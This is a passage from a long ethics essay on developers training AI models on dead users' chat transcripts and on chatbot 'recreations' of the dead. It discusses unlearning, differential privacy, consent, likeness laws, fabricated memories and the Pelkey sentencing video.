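Marian also repeats herself, and over two years she might have told the story of the quarrel with her brother 60 times. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes removing duplicate content from training data, but she would have used slightly different words each time. According to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), near-copies can cause memorisation too. Stored memory could make this worse. If the developer's training examples included the notes the system reads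 at the start of each chat, one line about her illness might appear hundreds of times.

A leak of Marian's words is still unlikely, and a stranger who saw them would probably not know whose they were, but her daughter might. Suppose her daughter asked a later model for help with a eulogy and it produced an odd phrase that Marian had used about dying. She could not tell whether this was a coincidence. If she complained to Anthropic, for instance, the company would want details such as the prompt and the response, and she would have to discuss her mother's secret with strangers to find out whether it had leaked.

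### Taking the data out again

The easiest remedy is to leave the conversations out of future training runs. A developer could promise an estate to do this, and would have to find every copy to keep the promise. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that the company separates chats from the user's identity before using them. This protects living users from curious staff, but it can also make a dead user's chats hard to find. A developer could keep a sealed list connecting each de-identified chat to an account and open it only for deletions, though the chats would then be less anonymous.

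Leaving Marian's chats out of the next training set may not remove every trace of them either. Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so a new model could still learn something from her chats through an older model trained on them.

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. With *exact* unlearning, the result is the same as if the developer had never used the data. The sure way to do this is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, but for a leading model that would be far too expensive to do for one user. A cheaper way is to divide the data into, say, 100 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. To remove Marian's conversations, the developer would retrain only the model trained on them, at about a hundredth of the cost. But each of the 100 models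 learns from much less data, so the combination is likely to be worse than one large model.

King and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered three companies, none of them a large chatbot developer, to delete both personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it. Such an order makes sense against a company that unlawfully took data from thousands of people, but a regulator is unlikely to make a developer destroy a model with millions of users because it was trained on one dead woman's chats.

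*Approximate* unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. Engineers might train it to give a different answer wherever it would have repeated Marian's words, then test whether the words still come out. This takes far less computation, but the passage may only be harder to extract, and further training sometimes brings such material back. Somebody would also have to keep a copy of Marian's secret so that the engineers could remove it. The developer could honestly tell her estate only that its tests no longer produced her words. Van Kempen and colleagues want the removal of a dead user's influence to be verifiable, and that assurance would not meet their standard.

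*User-level differential privacy* limits one person's influence during training, so there is less to remove afterwards. Imagine that the developer trains two models in the same way, one with all of Marian's conversations and one with none of them. For any result you care to name, such as "the model reveals her illness", the method guarantees that:

chance with her data ≤ e^ε × chance without her data + δ

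The same limit holds with the two chances swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and δ is a very small allowance for cases outside the limit. The developer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. If a model that had never seen Marian's chats would have a one in a million chance of producing her secret by luck, then, ignoring δ, training on her chats with ε set to 1 can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. With ε set to 8, the limit is about 3 in 1,000, so a company that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε has promised very little.

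To achieve this, the software works out how much each user's conversations would change the model and shrinks any change above a fixed limit. It then adds together the changes from many users, with enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The protection needs to be user-level because protecting each message separately gives a guarantee that weakens as messages add up. If ε is 0.1 for one message, it is 100 for a thousand messages, which gives no meaningful protection to someone who wrote every day.

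The noise makes the model less accurate, and the developer needs more data and computing power to compensate. The model also learns least about rare subjects. If only five users had Marian's illness, a method that hides each person's contribution will hide most of what the model could have learned from those five. The developer wanted her conversations partly for that knowledge.

Differential privacy is useful for dead users because the developer doesn't need to know who has died. The developer could promise every user that no later model would depend much on their conversations, and the promise would hold even if no relative ever wrote in. Differential privacy would not protect the stored transcripts or stop a model from learning about Marian from her brother's chats. It also doesn't help with models already trained without it.

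### The comparison with medical research

A developer that compares training with medical research can point out that doctors have always learned from people who died. Marian herself received answers from a model trained on other people's writing, so it seems fair for her writing to help the next patient.

Excluding dead users' conversations from training could harm people who are seriously ill. Suppose 100 users discuss the same cancer with a chatbot and 60 die of it. If the developer deletes those 60 users' conversations, only those of the 40 survivors will be left for training, and the model may make later patients too optimistic about their chances.

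But medical research on the dead has conditions. In England, patients can refuse to let the health service use their confidential information for research and planning. According to the NHS's *National Data Opt-Out*, the refusal stays on record after they die unless they had changed their minds. NHS Digital explains that it still applies because the duty of confidentiality still covers the information. Under guidance from the Oxford Big Data Institute, researchers cannot use data collected about people who opted out, even after those people have died.

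The English scheme includes patients who say nothing, which gives some support to a developer that relies on a default. But it is stricter in other ways. A refusal covers information the health service has already collected, whereas OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations. An outside committee, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, also advises on whether some uses of patients' information without consent should be exempt from the opt-out, while a developer decides for itself which uses of a dead user's chats are worthwhile.

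A medical study also normally publishes only statistics about a group of patients while the records stay with the researchers, whereas a developer offers the public a model that may contain some of the users' actual words. So the comparison supports training on dead users' conversations only if the developer accepts conditions like those on medical research, including an opt-out that covers old chats and review by someone outside the company.

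Living and dead users also differ in what they get in exchange for their chats. Bennett and Bennett (2026), in *Big Tech is Becoming the Executor of the Dead*, call the dead a "silent workforce" that raises the value of technology companies. Living users aren't paid for their chats either, but they get a service, often for free, while Marian no longer gets anything.

This complaint is worth little as a claim for wages. If a model earned its developer a billion dollars, and the developer shared all of it in proportion to the amount of text each source contributed, Marian's estate would get $50. The complaint is more convincing as one about power. One user's conversations are worth very little, but those of all dead users together may be worth a great deal, and none of those users can leave. Bennett and Bennett therefore ask for strict legal limits on training with dead people's data, not payments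 to heirs.

### Does it help to remove Marian's name?

A developer could answer most of these worries by saying that it removes personal information first, but the strength of that answer depends largely on what it removes. OpenAI has released a model, Privacy Filter, and uses a version of it in its own privacy work. The model looks for private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, as well as account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

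Suppose Marian wrote, "I haven't told my son about the chemotherapy, because he would give up his job to look after me." The filter would protect her bank details, but it would leave this secret in place because nothing in the sentence belongs to any of the eight categories.

The filter also misses some of the personal details it is meant to detect. In one standard test it found about 98 per cent of them. If Marian's transcript contained 500 and the filter did equally well on it, about ten would remain. OpenAI says the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review for medical text, so protecting Marian's privacy would require a person to read her chats.

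Better tools could solve part of this problem by rewriting Marian's conversations so thoroughly that not even her daughter would recognise them. The developer would then have mostly met its duty of confidence, since a secret that nobody can connect with Marian is hardly hers any more.

A developer that trained on Marian's chats without her permission would breach its duty to use her words only as she allowed, even if it removed her name first. Similarly, a hospital that promised a patient not to use her records for research would break that promise even if it used them without her name. Also, once the developer has cut the link between the chats and Marian's account, her family can't find out whether they were used, and a regulator would struggle to prove that they were. A developer should therefore check that it has permission before it de-identifies anything, and keep a record of the check.

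Marian gave only weak permission, by leaving a default setting unchanged. That might be enough for her questions about recipes and train times, but it seems too little for what she said about her illness and her brother, which she had kept from her own children. The developer could use an automatic system to exclude those conversations, so that no employee had to read them. The developer would lose the material it most wanted, but it could ask other patients for their conversations, including some who know they are dying and would like to help.

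## May a dead user be recreated from their conversations?

Training a general model on Marian's conversations would mix her words with those of millions of other people. Her daughter wants a system based almost entirely on Marian's words, so that she can type a question and get an answer that sounds like her mother. Refusing would deny a grieving person something she badly wants, but agreeing could reveal what Marian said in confidence and would attribute new sentences to someone who can no longer object.

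### How people make recreations

The quickest method is to tell a general language model whom to imitate, describe the person and paste in some of their messages. The model then continues in the same style. Joshua Barbeau did this on a website called Project December to simulate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, eight years after she died, using old texts, Facebook messages and a short description of her.

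A model can take in only a limited number of examples at once, so some makers add *retrieval*. The software cuts the old messages into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to each new question, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model along with the question. If Marian's daughter asks about a holiday in Wales, the model sees what Marian wrote about Wales. Some systems only retrieve passages. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a chatbot of his late father that answers only with exact quotations from the father's papers, according to *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024).

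*Further training* adjusts the model itself until it writes in the dead person's style by default. Eugenia Kuyda trained a neural network on texts from her friend Roman Mazurenko after he died in an accident. A model trained this way can imitate the person convincingly, but it is hard to tell which of the person's messages, if any, a particular answer is based on.

A recreation can also be given sound through *voice cloning*, in which a model learns the features of a voice from recordings and can then read any text aloud in it. Michael Bommer, who was terminally ill, recorded 300 phrases for the company Eternos, which used them to make a voice that can speak sentences he never said. Marian's typed chats would be no use for this, but her daughter may have kept some voicemails.

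A commercial recreation may combine several of these methods with filters that block certain topics. Even then, the same question can get a different answer each time, as Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe explain in *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (2026).

### What Marian's chats would add

The examples above mostly use messages to friends or family, or interviews the person gave for the purpose. Marian's transcript shows how she wrote to a machine. She might type "side effects week 3 worse??" to the chatbot but sign her texts to her daughter with a pet name that never appears in two years of chats. Much of the transcript is also the chatbot's writing, so a maker who carelessly trained on all of it would produce a recreation that sounds like an AI assistant.

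The subjects of Marian's chats would be unrepresentative too. She turned to the chatbot when something was wrong, so she told it a lot about her illness and her brother and probably very little about a pleasant lunch with her daughter. A recreation based on these chats might be more anxious and resentful than the woman her children knew.

The transcript is attractive mainly for its candour, which also makes it dangerous. Suppose the daughter asks the recreation, "Were you ever frightened?" The software searches for passages about fear and finds what Marian wrote during chemotherapy. Speaking as her mother, the recreation then tells the daughter something Marian had decided not to tell her. If the daughter kept asking questions, she could get most of the transcript.

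A developer that refuses to show relatives a transcript should therefore also refuse to make a recreation from it, unless the user agreed to one. Blocking the subject of illness would not be enough. If Marian's daughter asked when her mother found out she was ill, the recreation would have to dodge the question or pretend not to understand, and the developer would be keeping Marian's secret by having the recreation lie to her daughter.

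### Recreations with and without permission

Morris and Brubaker call a recreation *first-party* if the person made it of themselves and *third-party* if someone else made it. The person may still have authorised a third-party recreation, for example in a will. Bommer's recreation of himself is first-party, while Barbeau's recreation of Pereira is third-party. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) found no public record that Pereira had authorised it.

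The journalist James Vlahos made a third-party recreation of his father with his father's permission. When his father was dying, Vlahos recorded about a dozen hour-long interviews with him and built a "Dadbot" from the stories, jokes and songs. His father knew about the project and chose what to say. When Marian asked about her scan results, she didn't know that she might be supplying material for a recreation.

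Morris and Brubaker expect many first-party recreations to start as agents that answer a living person's email in her style and then continue after her death. Her agreement to have an agent answer her email is weak evidence that she wants her children to talk to it when she is gone.

A Character.AI user made a chatbot of Jennifer Crecente without anyone's permission. Her former boyfriend had murdered her in Texas in 2006, when she was 18. Her father, Drew, found the chatbot in October 2024 through an automatic Google alert. It used her name and yearbook photograph, and its profile described her as a video-game journalist, which she had never been, although her uncle Brian was one. Brian complained publicly, and Character.AI removed the bot for breaking its rules on impersonation.

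The bot's maker apparently had none of Jennifer's private messages, so the bot revealed nothing she had said in confidence. But it misrepresented her to strangers, and her father found it by chance. According to Kozlovski and colleagues, Character.AI allows characters modelled on dead people under broad disclaimers. A family may have to find an offensive one and complain before the company acts.

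### Whose consent should a maker need?

On the strictest view, only the dead person could have given permission. Spitale and Germani want evidence that, while alive, she intended to be recreated. They point out that someone might be happy for her family to read her diary but not for an AI system to use it to make new statements in her name. This seems right, and it means that a relative who is entitled to read her messages may still not be entitled to recreate her from them.

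Requiring the dead person's consent would forbid nearly all recreations of people who died before anyone thought to ask them, including some they would have enjoyed. Öhman and Floridi, who compared digital remains to a corpse, accept this and would not let companies recreate people's relatives and friends without consent. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, think such a ban is unworkable because a company can't easily check what a dead person agreed to. They would have the service ask the person making the recreation questions along the way, such as whether the dead person ever said how they wanted to be remembered. These questions might make a thoughtful daughter hesitate, but a daughter desperate to hear from her mother will probably give whatever answer lets her continue.

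Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also propose *mutual consent*, under which the people meant to talk to a recreation must agree too. They imagine a dying man, Henry, who secretly makes a recreation of himself and pays for twenty years of service. After his funeral, it starts emailing his two adult children. His son ignores the messages and gets more of them. His daughter finds the conversations comforting at first and then exhausting, but the company refuses to switch the recreation off because its contract is with Henry. The example shows that even clear consent from the dead person isn't enough.

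They would also keep recreations, except those of historical figures, out of public spaces such as social media, so that nobody comes across one of a dead relative without warning. Such a rule would have kept the bot imitating Jennifer Crecente off a public website.

If the dead person left no instructions, a company could ask the next of kin. Spitale and Germani attribute this fallback to Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, who don't require it. The best argument for it comes from medicine, where doctors often ask the family what an unconscious patient would have wanted. But the family is supposed to report the patient's wishes, and a relative who stands to gain is an unreliable source. Marian's daughter wants the recreation. Her son may be horrified by it, or want to question it about the illness. Even if they agreed, that would show only their own wishes.

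A relative's objection can matter more than a relative's permission, at least when a recreation is public. In March 2024 somebody posted synthetic videos in which the dead Chinese singer Qiao Renliang greeted his fans. His father said nobody had consulted the family and he wanted the videos taken down. The videos were hurting him, so he did not have to prove what his son would have thought. The argument for heeding a relative's objection is weaker when a recreation is private. If every relative had a veto, Marian's brother could stop her daughter from privately using letters Marian had sent her.

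### What consent leaves unsettled

Shi and DiFranzo argue that consent is not enough, because it covers only the moment when someone makes the recreation. Later, the company may change the underlying model, control may pass to a relative, or a private recreation may end up on social media. Bommer clearly consented to his recreation, but his wife was still unsure whether she would use it, and what it says in five years will depend on Eternos and the outside companies whose models it uses.

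Shi and DiFranzo read the public pages of 93 services to find out how they deal with such changes. The 53 that concerned dead people included static memorial sites as well as chatbots. Of those 53, 51 gave little or no clear information about who may authorise a recreation or memorial, and 49 were similarly unclear about how anyone could object. One researcher did most of the classification, and some services may have better procedures that they don't publish. But a person like Drew Crecente, who has no account, can usually see only the public pages.

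Shi and DiFranzo want each service to record who made a recreation, what gave them the right to make it, and which sources they used. People with a stake in it could ask for a review, which might lead to a correction or the removal of some material, but they would not get a veto. A review would help Marian's brother. Even if Marian had agreed to a recreation, she could not have agreed on his behalf to let it repeat her side of their quarrel to his nephew. A small company cannot judge who was right in an old family dispute, but it could leave the quarrel out.

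Kozlovski and colleagues raise a deeper problem with consent. They argue that in many decisions a person's values and reasons don't favour one option over the others, so she has to choose. Suppose Marian's daughter asks the recreation whether to sell the family house. Marian could sensibly have said yes or no, and her messages don't determine which. If the recreation says "sell it", the system has made a choice that Marian never made. If it saves its answers and builds on them, it may become less like her every year. Marian could have agreed to be recreated, but neither she nor the company could have known what the recreation would say on her behalf.

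The daughter's friends are also guessing when they tell her, "Your mother would have wanted you to sell," but she can weigh that as a friend's opinion, whereas the recreation says "I want you to sell" in her mother's manner. The problem is much smaller for a recreation that only retells Marian's stories, so it supports limiting what recreations do, such as barring them from advising on important decisions, rather than banning them all.

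### Likeness laws and labels

More than 20 American states recognise a *right of publicity* after death, which lets heirs control commercial uses of a person's name or image. *Governing ghostbots* (Harbinja, Edwards and McVey, 2023) describes the New York law that took effect in 2021. For 40 years after death, it protects people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, if an heir registers a claim. It also restricts realistic digital replicas of dead actors, singers, dancers and musicians. Under the 2021 version, a maker could avoid liability for a replica by stating conspicuously that the rights holder had not authorised it.

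California has a similar right of publicity, and passed a law in 2024 on digital replicas of the dead in certain films and other expressive works. Louisiana lets people block unauthorised commercial use of someone's identity, including through digital replicas, for 50 years after death.

These laws would do little for Marian. California and New York protect only public figures, according to Kozlovski and colleagues, and Marian's daughter doesn't want to sell anything. In *A Right to Be Left Dead*, Bartholomew (2024) criticizes the New York and Louisiana laws for treating the living and the dead alike. He argues that death greatly weakens a person's claim to privacy and makes the public less likely to mistake a replica for a real endorsement. He proposes a narrower, time-limited right that would also exclude Marian, because it requires "prior exploitation", which presumably means that the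 person made money from her identity while alive.

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on labels, requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot or a realistic synthetic video is artificial. This helps a stranger who comes across a video of Qiao Renliang, but Marian's daughter already knows her mother is dead. She may not know which sentences her mother wrote and which the system made up, and she can't learn this from a label saying "AI-generated".

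The Act also prohibits systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities, including a person's "specific social or economic situation", to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. Kozlovski and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether bereavement counts as such a vulnerability. A good test case would be a recreation of a woman's dead husband that begged her not to abandon it on the day her subscription expired.

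China also requires labels on synthetic media, under rules from 2022 and more detailed ones from 2025. Its privacy law lets close relatives ask a company to delete a dead person's data. In Britain, Ofcom said in 2024 that the Online Safety Act's rules for user-shared chatbots can cover "virtual clones" of the dead. Those rules could apply to a bot like the one of Jennifer Crecente, but perhaps not to a recreation that only Marian's daughter could use.

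### Controlling the result or the data

In 2023 the American writer Colette Shade responded to a new recreation service by tweeting, "Writing a will right now so no one can do this to me." Such a will might achieve little, because courts generally don't enforce personal wishes in wills, such as a wish for cremation. Harbinja and colleagues propose an exception, a "do not bot me" clause that would be binding unless the public interest outweighed it. People could put it in a will or record it in a company's settings. Companies that sell recreations would have to check a searchable register before making one, and could face civil or even criminal penalties for ignoring a refusal.

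In *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025), Haneman, a law professor at the University of Georgia, proposes instead to control the source material by letting estates delete a dead person's data. She suggests that existing law is probably enough to deal with unauthorised commercial recreations. According to Peacock's *When the Dead Text Back* (2025), a representative would exercise the deletion right on the dead person's behalf within a twelve-month period, which Haneman regards as a compromise between the interests of the dead and those of society.

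She prefers to control the data for several reasons. Most Americans die without a will, and dying without one is more common among women, people with low incomes, and Black and multiracial Americans. A protection that depended on a clause in a will would therefore miss most people. A representative could ask for deletion even if the person had left no instructions. A duty to delete would also push companies to plan for users' deaths.

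Deletion also interferes less with what living people may say. A law against recreations has to distinguish a forbidden chatbot from a novel, a parody or a daughter's private letter in her mother's voice. A company can delete a file without anyone making that distinction.

Deletion can also be more reliable than an instruction. Harbinja and colleagues mention two writers who wanted their unfinished work destroyed. Franz Kafka's wishes were not followed, but a steamroller crushed the hard disk that held Terry Pratchett's unfinished novels.

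The table applies each legal tool to a private recreation of Marian and to a public bot like Jennifer Crecente's.

| Legal tool | Marian's daughter makes a private recreation | A stranger makes a public bot of a murdered teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness rights in American states | Would not stop her, since she makes no commercial use of it | Doubtful, because the teenager's likeness probably had no commercial value |
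| EU labelling duty | Tells her something she already knows | Warns other users but leaves the bot online |
| Chinese rules | Her brother might be able to have the company's data deleted | Relatives might be able to have some of the data deleted |
| "Do not bot me" clause | Works only if Marian left one and the service checks | Unlikely to help, since few teenagers make wills |
| Haneman's deletion right | Removes the developer's transcript but not the texts on the daughter's phone | Would not stop it, since a name and a photograph are enough |

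Haneman's proposal would work well for Marian's transcript. The developer may hold the only copy, and if so, deleting it would prevent anyone from using it to make a recreation. The proposal would not have prevented Jennifer Crecente's bot, because its maker needed almost no data. Her father also found the bot 18 years after her death, long after a twelve-month period would have ended.

Like other rights that relatives exercise for the dead, this one could pass to someone who has a stake in the data. As personal representative, Marian's daughter could decide not to delete the transcript, while her son might delete it out of anger at being refused access. Deletion would also take the record away from historians and courts, even if the user had objected only to being recreated.

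The law could combine the two approaches. Control over data works best for records that only a company holds, and the company could block their use in recreations without destroying them. Public bots need a rule about the recreation itself, with a quick way for families to get the bots removed. Neither Haneman's right nor a register would be likely to cover private recreations made from messages the family already has, such as when a daughter pastes her mother's texts into an ordinary chatbot.

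### When the daughter asks an ordinary chatbot

Few developers seem to have published rules about this. OpenAI's 2023 usage policies, quoted by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, required a chatbot that simulated another person to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". Historical public figures were exempt. The policies would therefore have allowed a labelled recreation of Marian without her consent. OpenAI had earlier cut off Project December's access to its models because the site did not follow OpenAI's safety guidelines, but the site moved to other technology and still offers to "simulate the dead".

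A model can be stricter than the written policy. In van Kempen and colleagues' tests, for example, ChatGPT refused to impersonate the dead friend, but the request came from the friend's own account, which is a good reason for caution.

Suppose instead that Marian's daughter opens her own account, pastes in 20 texts from her mother, and asks the chatbot to answer as her mum. Marian wrote these messages to her daughter, so using them reveals no secret. Spitale and Germani compare talking to a recreation with writing letters to the dead, which many people find helpful. A flat refusal might send the daughter to a companion app with fewer safeguards. The model should generally help an adult who asks for this. If the user appears to be a child, it should decline gently, since Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska make a good case for restricting recreations to adults until someone has shown that they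 are safe for children.

Before it starts, the model should say that it will be imitating Marian from a small number of messages. It can then use her turns of phrase and mention things she wrote about. It should not claim to be watching over her daughter or promise that they will meet again. It should not start conversations, and it should drop the role as soon as the daughter asks.

The hardest moment will be when she asks something that only Marian could answer, such as "Did you ever forgive Uncle?" The model should step out of the role and say that the answer isn't in the messages. This will spoil the illusion, and she may be upset, but a made-up "yes" could affect how she treats her uncle for the rest of his life. Shi and DiFranzo point out that silence can also be evidence, because it shows that the person left no answer.

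The request is different if the daughter has copied the messages from Marian's conversations with her own chatbot. This is often clear from the messages, because people don't usually write "explain this scan result in simple terms" to their children. The daughter has already read them, so a refusal won't make them secret again. But Marian kept these things from her daughter, and a recreation would make it seem as if Marian had decided to tell her. Unless something suggests Marian would have agreed, the model should decline to play her from that material and offer to work from messages she sent to her daughter.

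Asking for an imitation of Marian is riskiest from her own account, because the system may already have a stored memory of her illness and her quarrel and could use both without the daughter pasting in anything. If someone using that account says its owner has died and asks the chatbot to speak as her, the model should stop drawing on the stored memory and explain how to report the death. The daughter can still use her own account to ask for an imitation based on the messages her mother sent her.

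## How faithful are recreations, and what do they do to the bereaved?

Suppose Marian's daughter gets the recreation of her mother, made only from texts Marian sent her, so no secret is at risk. She asks it about a seaside holiday, and it replies that it lost a shoe in the waves. If the texts never mention a shoe, the system has attributed to Marian a memory she may never have had.

A duty not to misrepresent the dead would seem to forbid this, though it can't forbid every invented line. Historical novelists write speeches for dead people, and hardly anyone objects, because readers know who wrote them. Guessing correctly isn't a full defence either. A man who forges his late wife's signature on a letter she would gladly have signed still passes off his decision as hers. The maker of a recreation should therefore mainly make sure that nobody mistakes the system's guesses for the person's own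 words. Even someone who thinks the dead can't be wronged could accept this duty for the daughter's sake, since she might be misled.

### Twenty-six people who used recreations

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a recreation for at least a month, and in some cases for two years. They found the participants in social media discussions of digital mourning and spoke to each for 40 minutes to an hour. The participants were 17 to 40 years old, and 20 were women. Half had recreated a grandparent and seven a parent. Most used a general-purpose chatbot, usually Doubao, rather than a service built for grief.

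A 29-year-old woman who had recreated her grandmother showed the recreation an old photograph. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck. The woman couldn't remember this, and told the interviewers she didn't know whether she had forgotten it, "or did the agent invent it?"

The participants invented a lot themselves. They chose which stories to put in, and the woman with the photograph left out anything she thought would shame the family. Some corrected a recreation when it sounded wrong. One man decided that his uncle's recreation forgot things because his uncle had been old. A woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that.

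It is hard to say that she wrongs her father by this, since people leave out the same things at funerals. But the recreation will keep agreeing with her, whereas a brother might remind her that their father had a temper.

### How a model comes up with a scarf

A language model writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the instructions and the conversation so far. It then adds one of the likelier pieces to the text and repeats.

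Suppose the instructions describe an affectionate grandmother who scolds, and the user uploads a photograph. In the stories and conversations the model learned from, a grandmother looking at an old photograph usually remembers something about it and seldom says she has no information about that day. The model is therefore likely to produce a small family anecdote without checking whether the event happened. Details such as wind and a scarf make the anecdote sound more like a real memory.

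Retrieval finds relevant passages in the person's old messages, which helps if they wrote about the subject. If they didn't, the software may still supply the closest passages, and the model will base its reply on those. A developer can train or instruct the model to answer "I don't know", but a recreation that often does so is a less convincing companion.

A company also has little commercial reason to insist on accuracy. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports on a small study suggesting that a recreation may feel real because it fits emotionally, even when it gets facts wrong. If so, customers may be quite satisfied with an inaccurate recreation.

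### Ward's argument about memory

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in a November 2026 paper that falsehoods generated by recreations can damage a mourner's memory of the dead person. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out her argument. She calls the harm *mnemonic distortion*, which occurs when such a falsehood becomes part of how we remember the person.

She thinks the main cause is that true and invented statements come in the same voice and style. She compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. You recognise much of it as correct, so you also believe the parts that are new to you, some of which the biographer made up. Grief may make the recreation's statements harder to check, and people tend to overestimate how accurate language models are. Mourners who only want to feel close to someone are also at risk. A woman who asks her father's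 recreation about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought, even if she didn't want one.

Ward accepts that memory is unreliable anyway, and claims only that recreations carry a distinctive risk. Most families, for example, have a story that somebody "remembers" only because others have told it so often. Telakivi, writing in the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology*, suggests treating conversational AI systems as "quasi-social partners" in shared remembering, which would make a recreation a little like a relative who reminisces with you.

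The comparison with a relative mostly supports Ward. If Marian's brother tells her daughter a story about a scarf, she can ask him where it happened and who else was there. He may be wrong or lying, but he had some chance of seeing it. A recreation had no such chance, and it can invent a witness if she questions it. Imagining a conversation with her mother carries less risk, because she knows she is making up both sides. A recreation can also produce new episodes every evening for years, which few relatives could do.

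Ward's argument shows that distortion could happen, but not how often it does. The woman with the photograph became suspicious, so her case shows confusion more than a false memory. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that chatbots can implant memories. In the study, 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. Straight afterwards, people interviewed by a generative chatbot had formed over three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who filled in a survey. The chatbot group still had as many false memories a week later.

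That experiment was designed to mislead, and it concerned strangers in a short film. Marian's daughter has known her mother all her life and would notice some mistakes at once. But she would be less able to spot those about the years before she was born, which may be what she most wants to ask about.

Ward thinks the risk depends on design. A recreation could quote Marian's words with their dates and present everything else as a guess. It could also speak about her in the third person: "Your mother wrote to you about that beach, but she didn't mention a shoe." This would be less like talking to Marian, but it would leave her daughter with memories she could trust.

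### The Pelkey video

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, who was 37, in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Before the sentencing on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, was struggling to write a *victim impact statement*, which tells the judge how a crime has affected people. She and her husband decided to make a video in which her brother would seem to speak for himself.

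They used family photographs, a YouTube video of him and software that cloned his voice. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Wales wrote the words herself and meant to sway the judge. She feared that the judge would otherwise know her brother only from autopsy photographs and footage of the shooting, according to *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026). Ten people spoke for Pelkey at the hearing, and the video came last.

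The figure in the video first said that it was a version of Pelkey made with AI. It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends. According to The Public's Radio's *After an Arizona man was shot*, it then said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

People disagree about whether that line forgave Horcasitas. The family's lawyer called the video "a message of forgiveness", and Gault writes that the figure forgives the killer. Pereira (2025), in *Murder victim 'speaks' beyond the grave in AI generated video at sentencing*, instead describes the figure as seeking forgiveness. But Wales told an audience at Harvard in October 2026 that she had deliberately stopped short of making her brother forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether he would have. Her account fits the words best, since a man can believe in forgiveness without yet having forgiven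 the person who shot him.

The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas. He also told the family that they had let Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it", according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). So he knew he was hearing the family's idea of Pelkey, but he still drew conclusions about Pelkey's own character from it.

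Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to the maximum of ten and a half years for manslaughter. The prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven. But Lang let him serve it at the same time as a sentence of more than two years for endangerment, so Horcasitas would serve less time overall than the prosecution had wanted, according to Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*.

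Horcasitas appealed. On 30 September, in *State v. Horcasitas* (2026), the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the manslaughter sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, believed he would have said these things, and had kept to the spirit of a statement he had written. The judges answered that the video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". They said it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes someone would have said and what that person did say.

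Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so he had to show a fundamental error. The judges couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it had, and they found that it had made the sentencing unfair. They accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video. The opening explanation that AI had made the figure did not help, partly because the figure also called itself "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, and the judges wrote that "[n]o disclaimer could cure that error."

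If the case comes back for resentencing, Wales plans to read the same script aloud in her own voice, which she says would be lawful. The judge would hear the same sentiments, but he would know throughout that a grieving sister was telling him what she thought her brother would say. The Arizona judges evidently thought that one label at the start isn't enough to keep a guess distinct from a person's own words.

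The court was protecting Horcasitas and didn't decide whether the video wronged Pelkey. Wales was more careful with her brother's voice than most makers of recreations are likely to be. She kept her own anger out of the script and didn't have him ask for a particular punishment. But she wanted the maximum sentence herself, and she used his face and voice to influence the judge who would set it. If Pelkey would have preferred mercy, the video may have helped bring about a punishment he wouldn't have wanted, even if every line was true to him. Fidelity therefore also depends on what people use a recreation for.

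### Comfort and harm

Many people who use recreations say they help. Most of the Fudan participants described some emotional relief. One woman felt guilty for having thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that it might be better if her grandmother died. She talked about this with the recreation and felt that her grandmother was forgiving her. "I know it is not real," she said, but it made her feel better. Another participant confided in a recreation of her grandfather after a friend had told her to move on.

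Others were wary. One man who had recreated a friend was afraid to truly treat it as his friend, because he didn't want to become attached, discover that it was just an AI system and be hurt again.

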